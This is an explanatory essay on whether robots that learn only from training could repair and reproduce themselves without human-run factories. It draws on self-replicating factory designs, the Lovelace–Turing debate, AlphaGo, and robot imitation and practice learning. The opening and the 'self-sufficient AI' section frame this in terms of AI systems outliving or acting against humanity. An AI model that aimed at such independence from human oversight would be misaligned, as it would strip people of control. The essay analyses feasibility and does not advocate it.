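# Whether robots limited to what they are taught could repair and reproduce themselves without human factories

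## The question and what it depends on

A self-reproducing machine is a machine, or a group of machines, that makes working copies of itself, which can then make further copies. The mathematician John von Neumann founded the theory of such machines in the late 1940s. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team outlined a factory for the Moon that would dig up lunar soil and turn it into a second factory. Freitas and Gilbreath published the proposal in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Nobody has built such a factory, but interest has returned, partly because robots now learn many of their movements, and partly because some researchers worry that AI systems could come to act against human interests. If an AI destroyed the electricians and chip makers it needed, it would destroy itself too, unless it had robots that could do their work.

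Many people think the dependence is permanent. A Nebraska Library Commission blog post tells librarians that robots "are just programmed" and that people will still be needed to build and maintain them. *3 jobs robots will never perform better than humans*, published by the robotics company Robotiq, makes the first claim more firmly: "A robot cannot act outside the boundaries of its programming." The argument can be written in three lines.

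1. A machine can do only what people teach it.
2. Nobody teaches machines to maintain and reproduce themselves unaided.
3. So machines will always need people, and the factories that people run.

The last line is the conclusion, but some people accept it for other reasons. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (2023) bases it on the difficulty of designing a body that sustains and copies itself, which the essay says only eons of evolution have achieved. Without such a body, the essay concludes, the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero". That argument doesn't depend on teaching, so each line needs its own test.

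In 1843, Ada Lovelace made a version of the claim that machines can do only what people teach them. The claim has two readings. If everything a machine does after training counts as taught, the claim is hard to dispute but rules nothing out, since even a robot that worked out how to rewind its own motors would count as taught. The stronger, reassuring reading is that a machine's abilities stop where its makers' instructions and examples stop. A single clear case of a machine solving a problem by a method nobody wrote down or showed it would disprove that reading. To be relevant to repair, the case would have to involve a physical problem.

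The claim that nobody teaches machines to keep themselves going describes what companies and laboratories do, and it could become false without anyone noticing. One firm may teach robots to change worn parts while another teaches them to assemble gearboxes, each because it is profitable. The claim holds as long as at least one step between ore and a working robot is still untaught. It would become false if separately taught tasks together covered every step, even if no firm set out to build a self-reproducing robot.

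The most important word in the conclusion is "always". A working demonstration would refute the conclusion, and a complete design that assigned a machine to every part and process would weaken it. The conclusion could be true even if both premises are false, because a robot that learns far beyond its lessons may still have poor hands or no way to make a chip. It could also be false even if machines only follow orders. Von Neumann imagined a machine that copies itself by following a tape of instructions "without really understanding what it is doing", as Freitas and Gilbreath put it, and whoever wrote the tape would have taught it everything.

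### What a robot consists of

A robot has to be able to sense its surroundings and act on them. Engineers largely agree on this, according to the technology website Explain that Stuff, but they have long argued over whether a robot also needs anything like thought. Two small humanoids, both described in papers by their builders, are examples of such robots. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes Berkeley Humanoid Lite, which weighs 16 kg and stands 0.8 m tall. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes Lightbot 0, which weighs 18.9 kg, stands 0.9 m tall and has 21 powered joints.

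Each powered joint has an actuator, a part that produces movement, usually a motor with its gearing. Electric motors turn fast but weakly, so a precision gearbox called a reducer trades speed for turning force. The Berkeley team 3D-prints its gearboxes. The sensors include encoders, which measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit, which detects how the body tilts and accelerates. Lightbot 0 also has a depth camera on its chest, tilted 30 degrees downward to see the ground just ahead of its feet. The Berkeley robot's battery lasts about 30 minutes, and its computer is a small PC in the middle of the torso.

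The computer runs the policy, the learned program that turns the robot's sensor readings into movements. Lightbot 0's policy runs 50 times a second. In each cycle it takes in the latest readings and sends commands to the joints, the actuators move, and the sensors register the result for the next cycle. The policy runs on a module that draws between 7 and 25 watts, and it needs no motion-capture cameras or other outside equipment to track the robot's position. In that sense the robot already walks on its own, but its camera comes from Intel and its computing module from NVIDIA, and none of its abilities bring it any closer to making either.

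### Programming and training

To program a robot, a person writes the rules it follows, such as "when the foot touches the ground, straighten the knee." To train one, a person writes a learning procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called a policy, until its outputs are good enough. In imitation learning, the procedure adjusts the policy to match recorded human demonstrations more closely. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead tries movements, a formula scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring movements more likely. This takes a very large number of attempts, usually in simulation. The Berkeley robot's walking policies were trained by reinforcement learning, so nobody wrote the numbers that make it walk, and an engineer cannot read them like a written program.

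People still choose the robot's body, its task, the scoring formula and the simulated ground. The builders of Lightbot 0 could not directly transfer the recorded movements of full-size people to a small robot with weak motors, so they had to design the data and the order of the lessons around that limit. A trained robot may also fail when it meets something unlike its training, a problem engineers call distribution shift.

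The older picture remains common, at least for chatbots. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports a poll in which 45% of respondents thought that an AI looks up the exact answer in a database and another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better, at 27%. If robots also worked from databases and scripts, the claim that they are limited to what they are taught would be nearly true by definition, since a database holds only what someone put there. A trained robot is not necessarily limited in this way, but training does not guarantee any particular ability either. For example, a policy that has learned to cross rough ground has not learned to change a bearing.

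### Repair, replacement and reproduction

A robot's ability to repair itself is separate from its ability to copy itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same NASA study, distinguished five kinds of behaviour in such machines: production, replication, growth, evolution and repair. They defined repair as anything a machine does to itself, including replacing worn subunits, that leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity unchanged. By this definition, a robot that fits itself with a new motor has repaired itself, even if the motor came from a factory.

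Replacing the whole robot, by contrast, requires no repair skill but does require a supply of new robots. The size of that supply depends on how long each robot lasts. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee gave the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory, which no business could afford. He conceded that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could accept such robots and keep repairing or replacing them. The number of replacements per year is the number of robots divided by their working life in years, so a thousand robots that last a week would need about 52,000 repairs or replacements a year, while a thousand that last ten years would need 100.

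Self-reproduction requires more than either, because the copy must also be able to make copies. How hard that is depends on what the surroundings provide. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot, which makes its "reproduction" easy but worthless. Requiring a machine to create its copy out of nothing would be just as useless, since no animal does that either. For cases between these extremes, engineers use the notion of closure, which is the share of the parts, materials, energy and information needed for a copy that the system can supply itself. Whatever it must receive from outside is an imported part, as nearly everything is in the fuse example.

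In *Fifty years*, a survey of research on self-replication, Sipper notes that replication can be distinguished from reproduction, as in biology. Replication then means making an exact duplicate, and reproduction means copying with variation, which allows evolution. Most of the works he covers treat the words as synonyms. Exact copies would be enough to start a robot industry, but one that had to last for centuries would probably need to change its designs as particular ores ran out.

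The answer also depends on whether each machine must copy itself or a group of machines can do the copying together. In the lunar design of Freitas and Zachary, mining robots dig and haul soil, a team of five paving robots melts it into slabs for the foundation, and separate sections of the factory extract the chemicals, form the parts and assemble them. None of these machines could copy itself, and none needs to, because the factory as a whole does the copying. Freitas and Gilbreath record an old objection that an assembly line can make an automobile, but no number of automobiles will ever construct an assembly line. This is true of automobiles, but it shows little about a population of different machines that divide the labour. A single humanoid with a toolbox is therefore the wrong thing for either sceptics or believers to picture.

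### Three meanings of "without human factories"

"Without human factories" can mean using unstaffed factories, which are existing factories that run with no staff. Freitas and Zachary describe the 1980 announcement by FANUC, a Japanese maker of machine-tool controls and robots, of a plant where robots would build other robots under 100 supervisors. Output was planned to grow to $300 million a year with a staff of 200, less than a tenth of what an ordinary plant of that output needed. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives a later estimate that FANUC's robots build 50 robots in every 24-hour shift and run untended for up to 30 days. Hannover Messe's *The last one turns off the lights* (2025), from the industrial trade fair, describes a Xiaomi plant in Changping whose eleven lines make a smartphone every three seconds with no human involvement, but adds that production in practice is mainly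 "lights-sparse", with people still stepping in. In this sense the answer is already a partial yes, but only for the work done inside the factory, which still needs chips and steel made elsewhere and people to return after each untended run.

Inherited factories, which machines must keep working after the people who built them disappear, are a harder case. The machines start with an enormous advantage, since every lithography tool and power station is already in place, but everything is wearing out from the first day. Lee imagines that all the semiconductor industry's employees vanish while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge that skilled workers have but manuals lack, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a fault. Cotra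 replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or that the systems will be good enough at experimenting to recover it by trial and error. Her first reply changes the thought experiment more than it answers it, because an AI that already ran the plant would not be starting from the textbooks. Whether companies will put any AI in that position is an open question, and Lee doubts that the savings on staff are large enough to make them do so.

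In the most demanding meaning, robots build an industry from raw materials, without inheriting any factories. The standard example is the lunar factory. The NASA team proposed landing a 100-ton seed, the initial set of machines from which a self-reproducing system grows. The seed would have access only to local resources and established ways of processing materials. People on Earth would still build it, but on the Moon it would have none of what surrounds a factory on Earth, such as suppliers, roads and a power grid. There are theoretical arguments and paper designs for this meaning, and the answer depends mostly on closure, which hardly matters for an unstaffed plant that receives regular deliveries.

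Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. A dark factory in China, which runs with few or no workers on the floor, does not show that robots could mine the copper it needs. Similarly, machines might be able to keep a power station they inherited from humans running even if building an industry from scratch would be difficult.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone, self-sufficient AI, that requires people to specify which dependence they mean. She defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The infrastructure consists of the chips the systems run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. She and Lee disagree by decades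 about when, if ever, this will happen.

The copies in this definition are copies of the AI systems, and robots are a means of producing them. At first, smaller or more efficient models could allow more copies to run on the same chips. Eventually, Cotra argues, those savings would run out and growth would require mining quartz, making silicon wafers, and constructing new buildings and power sources. Self-sufficient AI would therefore start with factories inherited from humans. To sustain itself "indefinitely", it would eventually have to replace every inherited machine, since all of them wear out, with one that machines had made from raw materials. It would still need some working plant to start from.

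The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. Cotra points out that developers could have an AI capable of running every stage of its own production and still not put it in charge. If people kept building and maintaining the power plants themselves and then all died, the AI might struggle to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their operations soon after the technology allows it, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee instead expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job, with a person hired to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot or repairing it when it breaks. An economy could have very capable machines and still depend on people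 in this way for a long time, so it would not be self-sufficient.

It would, however, need fewer people than before, and Cotra would like someone to track the number. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers. She wants a stage-by-stage map of the whole production chain that shows what people do, what machines do, and how many of the people could disappear without affecting the AI systems.

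## Whether a machine can do more than it is taught

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unbuilt design for a general-purpose mechanical calculator that would take its instructions from punched cards. She began Note G, one of the long notes she added, by warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a mathematical analysis, she said, but could not anticipate one.

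Lovelace's limit applies to methods. People had to know which operations would solve a problem, but nobody had to work out the answer beforehand. For example, astronomers had published competing values for about 295 coefficients of the Moon's motion, and only 101 of them agreed exactly in sign and size, so she expected the engine to supply figures that people kept getting wrong. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, she also imagined the engine composing elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could process.

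### Hartree and Turing

A century later the British physicist Douglas Hartree applied the idea to electronic computers. In 1946 he wrote to the *Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain", because the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". He supported this in a 1949 book by quoting Lovelace. Hartree seems to have been the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work, according to Gonçalves (2024) in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. His main opponent was the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves recounts that Hartree valued computers for their speed and had physics, logistics, energy and warfare in mind, whereas Turing was thinking of biology and cognition.

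Hartree's book was less dismissive than his letter. Turing (1950) quotes the lines after the Lovelace passage, where Hartree calls it a "stimulating and exciting question" whether electronic equipment could learn through something like a conditioned reflex. Hartree said only that the machines of Lovelace's time did not seem to have this property. Turing agreed, but added that the Analytical Engine was universal, which Lovelace and Babbage had probably missed. With enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other digital machine, so if any digital machine could learn, Babbage's could too.

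Turing's best-known reply is that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency". He was surprised because he calculated in a hurry, guessed that two voltages would be the same, and forgot that he had guessed. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to overlook that someone can know a fact without knowing everything that follows from it. A machine that only works out consequences can therefore add something new, and people can write every line of a program without knowing what it will do. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that turned one sixteen-figure number into another, and he defied anyone to predict the next output from the earlier ones.

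Turing also had a more constructive reply, which takes up the last part of the paper. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that at this rate sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, even if none of their work had to be thrown away. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, modelled on the mind of a child, and educate it. He had already built one such "child machine", which tended to repeat whatever came before a reward signal and to avoid whatever came before a punishment signal. It learned a few things, though he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone who uses a computer for a calculation wants a clear picture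 of its state at every moment.

In his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing accepted that Lovelace had described how people used computers at the time, with a mathematician planning each calculation in detail. He denied that she had described how people could use them. He also noticed that readers tend to add the word "only" to her sentence. A machine that is working properly does only what people order it to do, but they need not understand what their orders will lead to, just as a gardener need not understand germination to grow a plant from seed. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

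The seed is a good analogy, but even a seed has limits. A gardener who knows nothing about germination can still be sure that a bean will not grow into an oak. Turing established that people's understanding does not limit what a machine can do, but something else may.

### Surprise is a poor test

Philosophers have objected that Turing answered a different claim from the one Lovelace made. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, points out that Lovelace wrote about originating things and never mentioned surprise. Originality and surprise often occur separately. An unrecognised artist may break with every accepted norm without surprising anyone, and someone who follows instructions to the letter may surprise a whole audience. Delacroix calls surprises like Turing's voltages trivial because they arise from people's limited capacity to store and process information.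 She adds that a mother who cannot predict what her toddler will do next does not usually call the toddler original.

Abramson defends Turing, whom he reads as asking for more than surprise. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that the learning machine was Turing's real answer to Lovelace. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, states the condition he finds in Turing's texts: for a computer to think, its behaviour must be unpredictable even to someone who has its program. To show why the last clause is needed, he imagines a composer who writes a program that plays back her own old symphonies and dies without telling anyone what it does. The audience cannot predict the music, but nobody would say that the computer composed it. Turing ruled out a similar trick in a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes. He said that arranging a machine's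 experiences so that they built it up into "a previously intended form" would be cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed an even stricter test in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*. They argued that a machine should count as creative only if its designers, knowing how it works, cannot explain how it produced the result. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2020), the engineer Robert J. Marks told Bringsjord that nothing he had seen in the news really passed this test. Marks said that computers, including those that use deep learning, "do what they're trained to do", and that being surprising does not make a result creative.

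For repair and reproduction, the relevant question is whether a machine can succeed at a task when nobody has given it the method. Tests of surprise or originality don't measure this. Turing's small number program was unpredictable but would have been useless in a workshop, and good repair work may be entirely predictable.

### Three senses of "taught"

People can teach a machine by giving it the steps of a task, examples, or only a goal and a score that measures how close each attempt came. Whether the machine can do only what people teach it depends on which of these methods they use.

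When Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do only what people know how to order it to do, she was thinking of step-by-step instructions, and her claim is true of machines that follow them. Note G ends with a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many parts of mathematics. The engine works out each number from the ones before it. The numbers might be new to everyone, but every method in such a program comes from a person, and the engine would never find a better one.

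A machine taught by example can often handle cases it was not shown. After training on thousands of photographs of bolts, a neural network will usually recognise a bolt in a new photograph, although nobody wrote a rule for telling bolts from nails. The training produced the rule, and no engineer can say exactly which objects will satisfy it. But a machine that only copies cannot tell whether another method is better than the one in its examples, so it will tend to stay close to what people already do.

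When people train a machine with a score, they specify the result and leave the method open. Turing described a limit on this kind of teaching that still matters. If rewards and punishments are the teacher's only way of communicating, he wrote, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text as in the game of Twenty Questions. A human teacher who gives each reward in person can therefore convey little, but if a computer can calculate the score itself, it can deliver millions of them.

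The clearest example of a machine doing more than it was taught comes from Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its developers first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human player's next move more than half the time. They then had the program play against itself and used the outcomes to train another network to estimate which side would win from any position. During a match, the program searched possible continuations and used both networks to choose among them.

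No expert had thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game worth playing. Its developers later reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human making the move at about one in ten thousand. A program that only copied its examples would almost never have made it. AlphaGo did because its search, using what the program had learned by playing itself, rated the move as more likely to win.

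The claim that a machine can do only what it is taught fails for AlphaGo's move if "taught" means given the steps, since nobody at DeepMind told the program to play there or could have. It also fails if "taught" means given examples, because the examples pointed away from the move. The claim is true only if teaching includes everything people supplied: the rules of Go, the definition of a win and the learning procedure. AlphaGo stayed within that teaching, since it never did anything except try to win at Go. But in this broad sense people "taught" it a move they did not know was good, so a machine limited to what it is taught can still go beyond what people know.

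In *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), a shorter essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Delacroix accepts that AlphaGo's move was more than a trivial surprise, since it made experts rethink the game, but she denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The move was one of the many that the rules allow, and in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* she calls it "generative" rather than original. Finding it took what she calls operational autonomy, which a pupil has after mastering long division. Originating something takes creative autonomy, the ability to question rules and conventions and change them in a way that other people can take up.

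This may well be the right account of originality, and if so, Lovelace's point still holds, but it does not help the argument about robots. A robot with a seized gearbox has to find a movement, among all those physics allows, that frees the gears without breaking them. This is the same sort of problem as finding a winning move among the legal ones, so operational autonomy would be enough, and the robot would not have to overturn any conventions.

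### How far a score can lead

In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without human examples. It started from the rules and random play, and after three days and nearly five million games against itself, it won all hundred games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training it found many of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some for variants that no human had played. So training against a score can replace recorded expertise as well as extend it, at least in a game.

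Go has fixed rules and a huge supply of practice games, so a fairer test uses problems that people had tried and failed to solve. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on problems where a program can check the answer. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones are changed again in the next round. One result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two four-by-four matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Since a four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for matrices of complex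 numbers and, like Strassen's, also works on the blocks of larger matrices.

Its developers tried the system on more than fifty open problems. By their count, it matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. The language models had probably absorbed a great deal of published mathematics and only recombined it, but the method with 48 multiplications was not in the literature for them to copy, and most human mathematics also recombines what came before. Turing made the same point about people when he asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

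These cases contradict the reassuring reading of Lovelace, that machines can do no more than they are taught. But they all rely on a score that a computer can calculate quickly, cheaply and without error. A program can play five million games of Go in three days. Nobody can give a robot five million seized gearboxes, and it may take a month of use to confirm that a repair worked. Learning from a score achieves the most when trials take little time and money, which is true of repair only if a simulation is accurate enough to replace practice on real machines.

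### Where learned skill breaks

The sceptic's best evidence comes from the same game. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. After developers retrained KataGo on such positions, researchers trained new programs that beat it again.

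This is a stark example of distribution shift. KataGo had learned from an enormous number of games against itself, which took its skill well beyond anything people had taught it. Rings of this kind must have been rare in those games, though, and this left a weakness that a club player could exploit. Nobody had predicted where the weakness would be. A repair robot's position is easier because no opponent is searching for its weaknesses. But over decades a large robot industry would encounter corroded screws, flooded basements, counterfeit parts and combinations of faults that no training set contained. Some failures would only delay a repair, while others could stop the supply of something that every other repair depended on.

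People cope with such cases partly by learning as they go. Neural networks are at a disadvantage here because developers usually freeze their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before putting the networks to use. If a robot with frozen weights strips the head of a corroded screw, it will be just as likely to strip the next one. It can do better if it keeps a record of the first attempt and feeds it into the network along with the camera images. That works as long as the record is available and the network can already use it, but the underlying skill does not improve.

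In continual learning, a system keeps adjusting its weights during use. The main obstacle is that new lessons tend to overwrite old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 by training a small network to add one to other digits, then to add two. It forgot the first set of sums while learning the second. Researchers have since found several ways to reduce forgetting, such as mixing old examples in with the new ones, restricting how much the weights most important to earlier tasks can change, or giving each task some weights of its own. Each method requires more storage, reduces flexibility or makes the network larger. Turing recognized that any ability to learn carries some risk of forgetting, writing that if learned processes gave completely certain results, "they could not be unlearnt".

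A learner can also become too slow to change its estimates. Bayesian methods revise a model's estimates as evidence comes in, and according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's essay, their uncertainty can shrink almost to zero as data accumulate. New evidence then barely changes the estimates. Suppose a robot estimates the friction in its elbow by averaging all its past readings. After 10,000 readings, the bearing starts to fail and the friction jumps to a new level. The next reading moves the average by only one part in 10,001 of the difference, and the robot needs 10,000 readings at the new level before its estimate has moved halfway. Engineers can fix this by giving recent readings more weight, but then ordinary noise will disturb the estimate more. A person or another learning process still has to set how quickly old readings lose weight.

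These limits are serious for a single robot but matter less to a large group, because not every member has to learn on the job. The robots can send records of their failures to a data centre, which retrains the policy on old and new cases together and copies the result to all of them. This is not possible in a human trade, where every apprentice has to start from the beginning. The weak point is that someone still has to notice when a repair that looked sound was not, decide what its score should have been, and check that the new policy has not lost an old skill. If people do this work, the robots still depend on them, even though no person teaches any individual robot. Machines could do it only if they had a reliable way to tell success from failure in the physical world, which is harder than telling who has won a game of Go.

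### Reproduction is something people know how to teach

Even if the sceptic is right that machines never get beyond what people can tell or show them, they would not necessarily need human factories. Lovelace limited machines to "whatever we know how to order", and people already know how to mine copper, wind motors, make robots and build the factories needed. That limit would therefore allow a machine to reproduce itself without having an original idea, as von Neumann's tape-following machine would.

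A sceptic who argues that robots could not repair and reproduce themselves without human factories, because they can do only what they are taught, must also assume that people cannot teach them some of the necessary know-how. The fact that no individual knows how to make a robot from ore is not enough, since machines can divide the labour as people do. But when labour is divided, a single missing skill could stop the whole process, so the sceptic needs only one necessary step that cannot be taught.

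The most likely candidates are steps that depend on tacit knowledge, which Lee and Cotra disagreed about for chip plants. Machines might acquire this knowledge from recordings and measurements of skilled workers made while they are still on the job. This is teaching by example, and it requires the cooperation of the workers, or at least of their employers. Once the workers are gone, the only way to recover the knowledge is by trial and error.

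AlphaGo Zero rediscovered in three days what people had learned from centuries of playing Go, because its trials were fast. A factory process is slower, and Turing's point about rewards helps estimate how much slower. Suppose that a furnace has 1,024 possible combinations of settings, that only one gives sound parts, and that each batch shows only whether it passed. Ten yes-or-no answers could identify the right combination if each ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, since 2^10 is 1,024. But a failed batch rules out only the combination that produced it, so the search takes about 512 batches on average. That is less than a year and a half at one batch a day, but about 128 years if each batch takes three months. Running a hundred furnaces side by side would reduce the 128 years to a little over one year.

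Real engineers do much better than this because they can examine a failed part for clues to why it failed. A crack near the surface may mean the part cooled too fast, and anyone who knows some metallurgy can then rule out hundreds of combinations at once. Machines with the textbooks and good instruments could do the same. The time they would need to recover a lost skill therefore depends on how long each trial takes, how many they can run in parallel and how much they can learn from a failure. Better reasoning can reduce the number of trials, but it can't shorten a three-month batch.

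## How robots learn to move and handle objects

Robots learn agile movements such as walking and jumping from simulated trials. A stumble lasts only a second or two, and a computer can simulate thousands of them at once. Handling objects is much harder to simulate, so robots learn it mainly from recordings of people and then from practice on real hardware. A repair robot needs both skills because it has to reach the broken machine and then change a part.

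### Learning to walk in simulation

Engineers start with a virtual copy of the robot that has the same lengths, masses and motor strengths. A physics program calculates how this copy moves when its motors turn and its feet press on the ground.

The engineers then write a scoring formula. For walking, it might add a point for each moment the robot moves at the requested speed, subtract a little for the energy it uses, and subtract a lot for a fall. If walking loses more points for energy than it gains for speed, standing still scores best, and the policy will learn to do that.

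At first the policy's numbers are random and the robot falls over immediately. The training program adds small random variations to the policy's commands. When a variation leads to a better score than expected, the program adjusts the policy to make that command more likely in similar situations. Each adjustment is tiny, so training takes a huge number of trials. If a graphics processor simulates 4,000 copies of the robot at normal speed and each trial lasts 20 seconds, an hour yields 720,000 trials. One real robot would need about 167 days for the same number, even if it never broke and somebody picked it up after every fall.

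No simulation is exact. The real floor may be more slippery than the virtual one, a motor may be weaker when hot, and a command may arrive a few milliseconds late, so a policy trained in a single simulation may rely on details that are false in the real world. Engineers therefore give each simulated copy of the robot different friction, masses, motor strengths and delays, and shove it at random moments, a method called domain randomisation. A policy that works on all the copies will probably work on a real robot within the same range, even if none of the copies matches it. If the policy also receives the sensor readings from the last fraction of a second, it can adjust to current conditions, because a foot that slides further than usual is evidence of slippery ground. If the range is too wide, however, the policy may move poorly everywhere, for example by shuffling on carpet as well as on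 ice.

Finally, the engineers copy the trained policy to the robot's computer. The Berkeley Humanoid Lite robot walked using a policy transferred this way, with no further training on the hardware. If a robot stumbles, engineers can compare its sensor readings with the simulated ones, correct the simulation and train again.

### Why running came before threading a cable

Robots that can dance and run may not be close to doing a mechanic's work. In the debate with Cotra, Lee said that dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots because it is "just physics", whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

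Dancing mostly involves the robot's own body, which its builders know in detail. For Lightbot 0, 21 joint angles and six numbers for the position and tilt of its torso describe its posture completely, and its sensors measure the angles directly. If an engineer models a cable as a chain of 50 short links that can each bend in two directions, describing its shape takes 100 numbers, and the links have no sensors. The robot has to work out the shape from camera images in which its fingers hide the end that matters. Cables also differ in stiffness, and the engineer may not know how stiff this one is.

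Walking also tolerates more error than threading a cable through a hole. A foot can land two centimetres off target and the robot can correct with the next step, but a cable that is two millimetres off will hit the rim and buckle. To predict what happens then, a simulator has to model friction and bending accurately at a very small scale. *RoboArena* (2025), which describes a network of laboratories that compare robot policies on real hardware, warns that even carefully built simulations cover a limited range of tasks and are sometimes misleading about how well a policy works in reality.

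Practising on real objects avoids inaccurate simulation but makes trials slow again. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that slow interactions, costly resets, worn equipment, delayed rewards and safety risks make large-scale random exploration in the physical world generally impractical. A robot that tried random movements until a plug went into a socket would probably break the plug first. A robot therefore needs to start with a rough idea of what to do, which usually comes from a person.

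### Learning from demonstrations

To record a demonstration, an operator controls the robot remotely, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. The computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. Training then adjusts the policy to give the operator's commands a high probability in the situations where the operator gave them. It maximises the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *l*), where *o* is what the robot observes, *l* is the instruction in words, *a* is the operator's action and π is the probability that the policy assigns to that action. The logarithm heavily penalises the policy for giving the operator's action a probability near zero.

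The weakness of imitation is that errors compound. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of any position in the recordings, the policy has no examples of that situation, so its next movement is likely to be worse.

A vision-language-action model reduces this problem by learning from much more than demonstrations of a single task. It is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. They took a network already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on robot data. They wanted it to control wheeled robots with four cameras and two arms with simple two-jawed grippers. Only about 400 hours of their data came from robots of this type doing household tasks, in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6%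 of the examples came from other sources, including arms fixed to tables, laboratory robots and captioned pictures.

When the robot is told to clean the kitchen, the model first generates a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then a short series of movement commands to carry it out, at 50 commands a second. The web data helps the model recognise objects. When Black and colleagues left it out, the model became much worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from the robot data.

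They also varied the number of places where the mobile robots had collected data, from 3 to 104. Performance in new rooms generally rose with the number of places, and the model trained on all 104 did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. This is encouraging for repair robots, because nobody could record demonstrations in every basement where a pump might fail.

### Practice on the real robot

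In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) added practice on real hardware to a later model from the same company. They start with demonstrations, let the robot try the task, and label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network learns from these labels to estimate how many time steps remain until the task is done. If the estimate falls from 400 steps to 300 over 50 steps, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the training program gives those movements an advantage of +50. If the robot drops a cup and the estimate rises from 400 to 500 over the same 50 steps, the advantage is −150.

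The policy then learns from all the attempts, good and bad, with each movement labeled as high or low advantage. When the robot is working, the policy always gets the "high" label, so it produces the kind of movement that went with faster progress. This lets the robot learn from its failures, which ordinary imitation learning would only train it to copy.

The robot, a pair of fixed arms with two-jawed grippers, had 200 seconds to make a double espresso on a commercial machine, 200 to take a T-shirt or pair of shorts from a basket and fold it, 500 to fold a button-up shirt, and 600 to fold, label and stack a cardboard box. It succeeded in at least about 90% of attempts at every task except the button-up shirt. For the button-up shirt and the espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with earlier versions of the model. In a longer run,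 the robot made espresso for 13 hours. These speeds are modest, since most people could fold a T-shirt several times in 200 seconds.

People still judged every attempt, and in some practice runs an expert took over the controls to correct the robot's mistakes. The second network can detect many failures by itself, but it learned to do so from human judgements.

### Tests with new rooms, objects and robots

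Black and colleagues tested their model in three real homes that were not in its training data. They ran ten trials of each task in each home and measured the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. Each command named only the overall task, such as putting the dishes in the sink, and the robot chose the steps itself. It did consistently well on tasks lasting two to five minutes.

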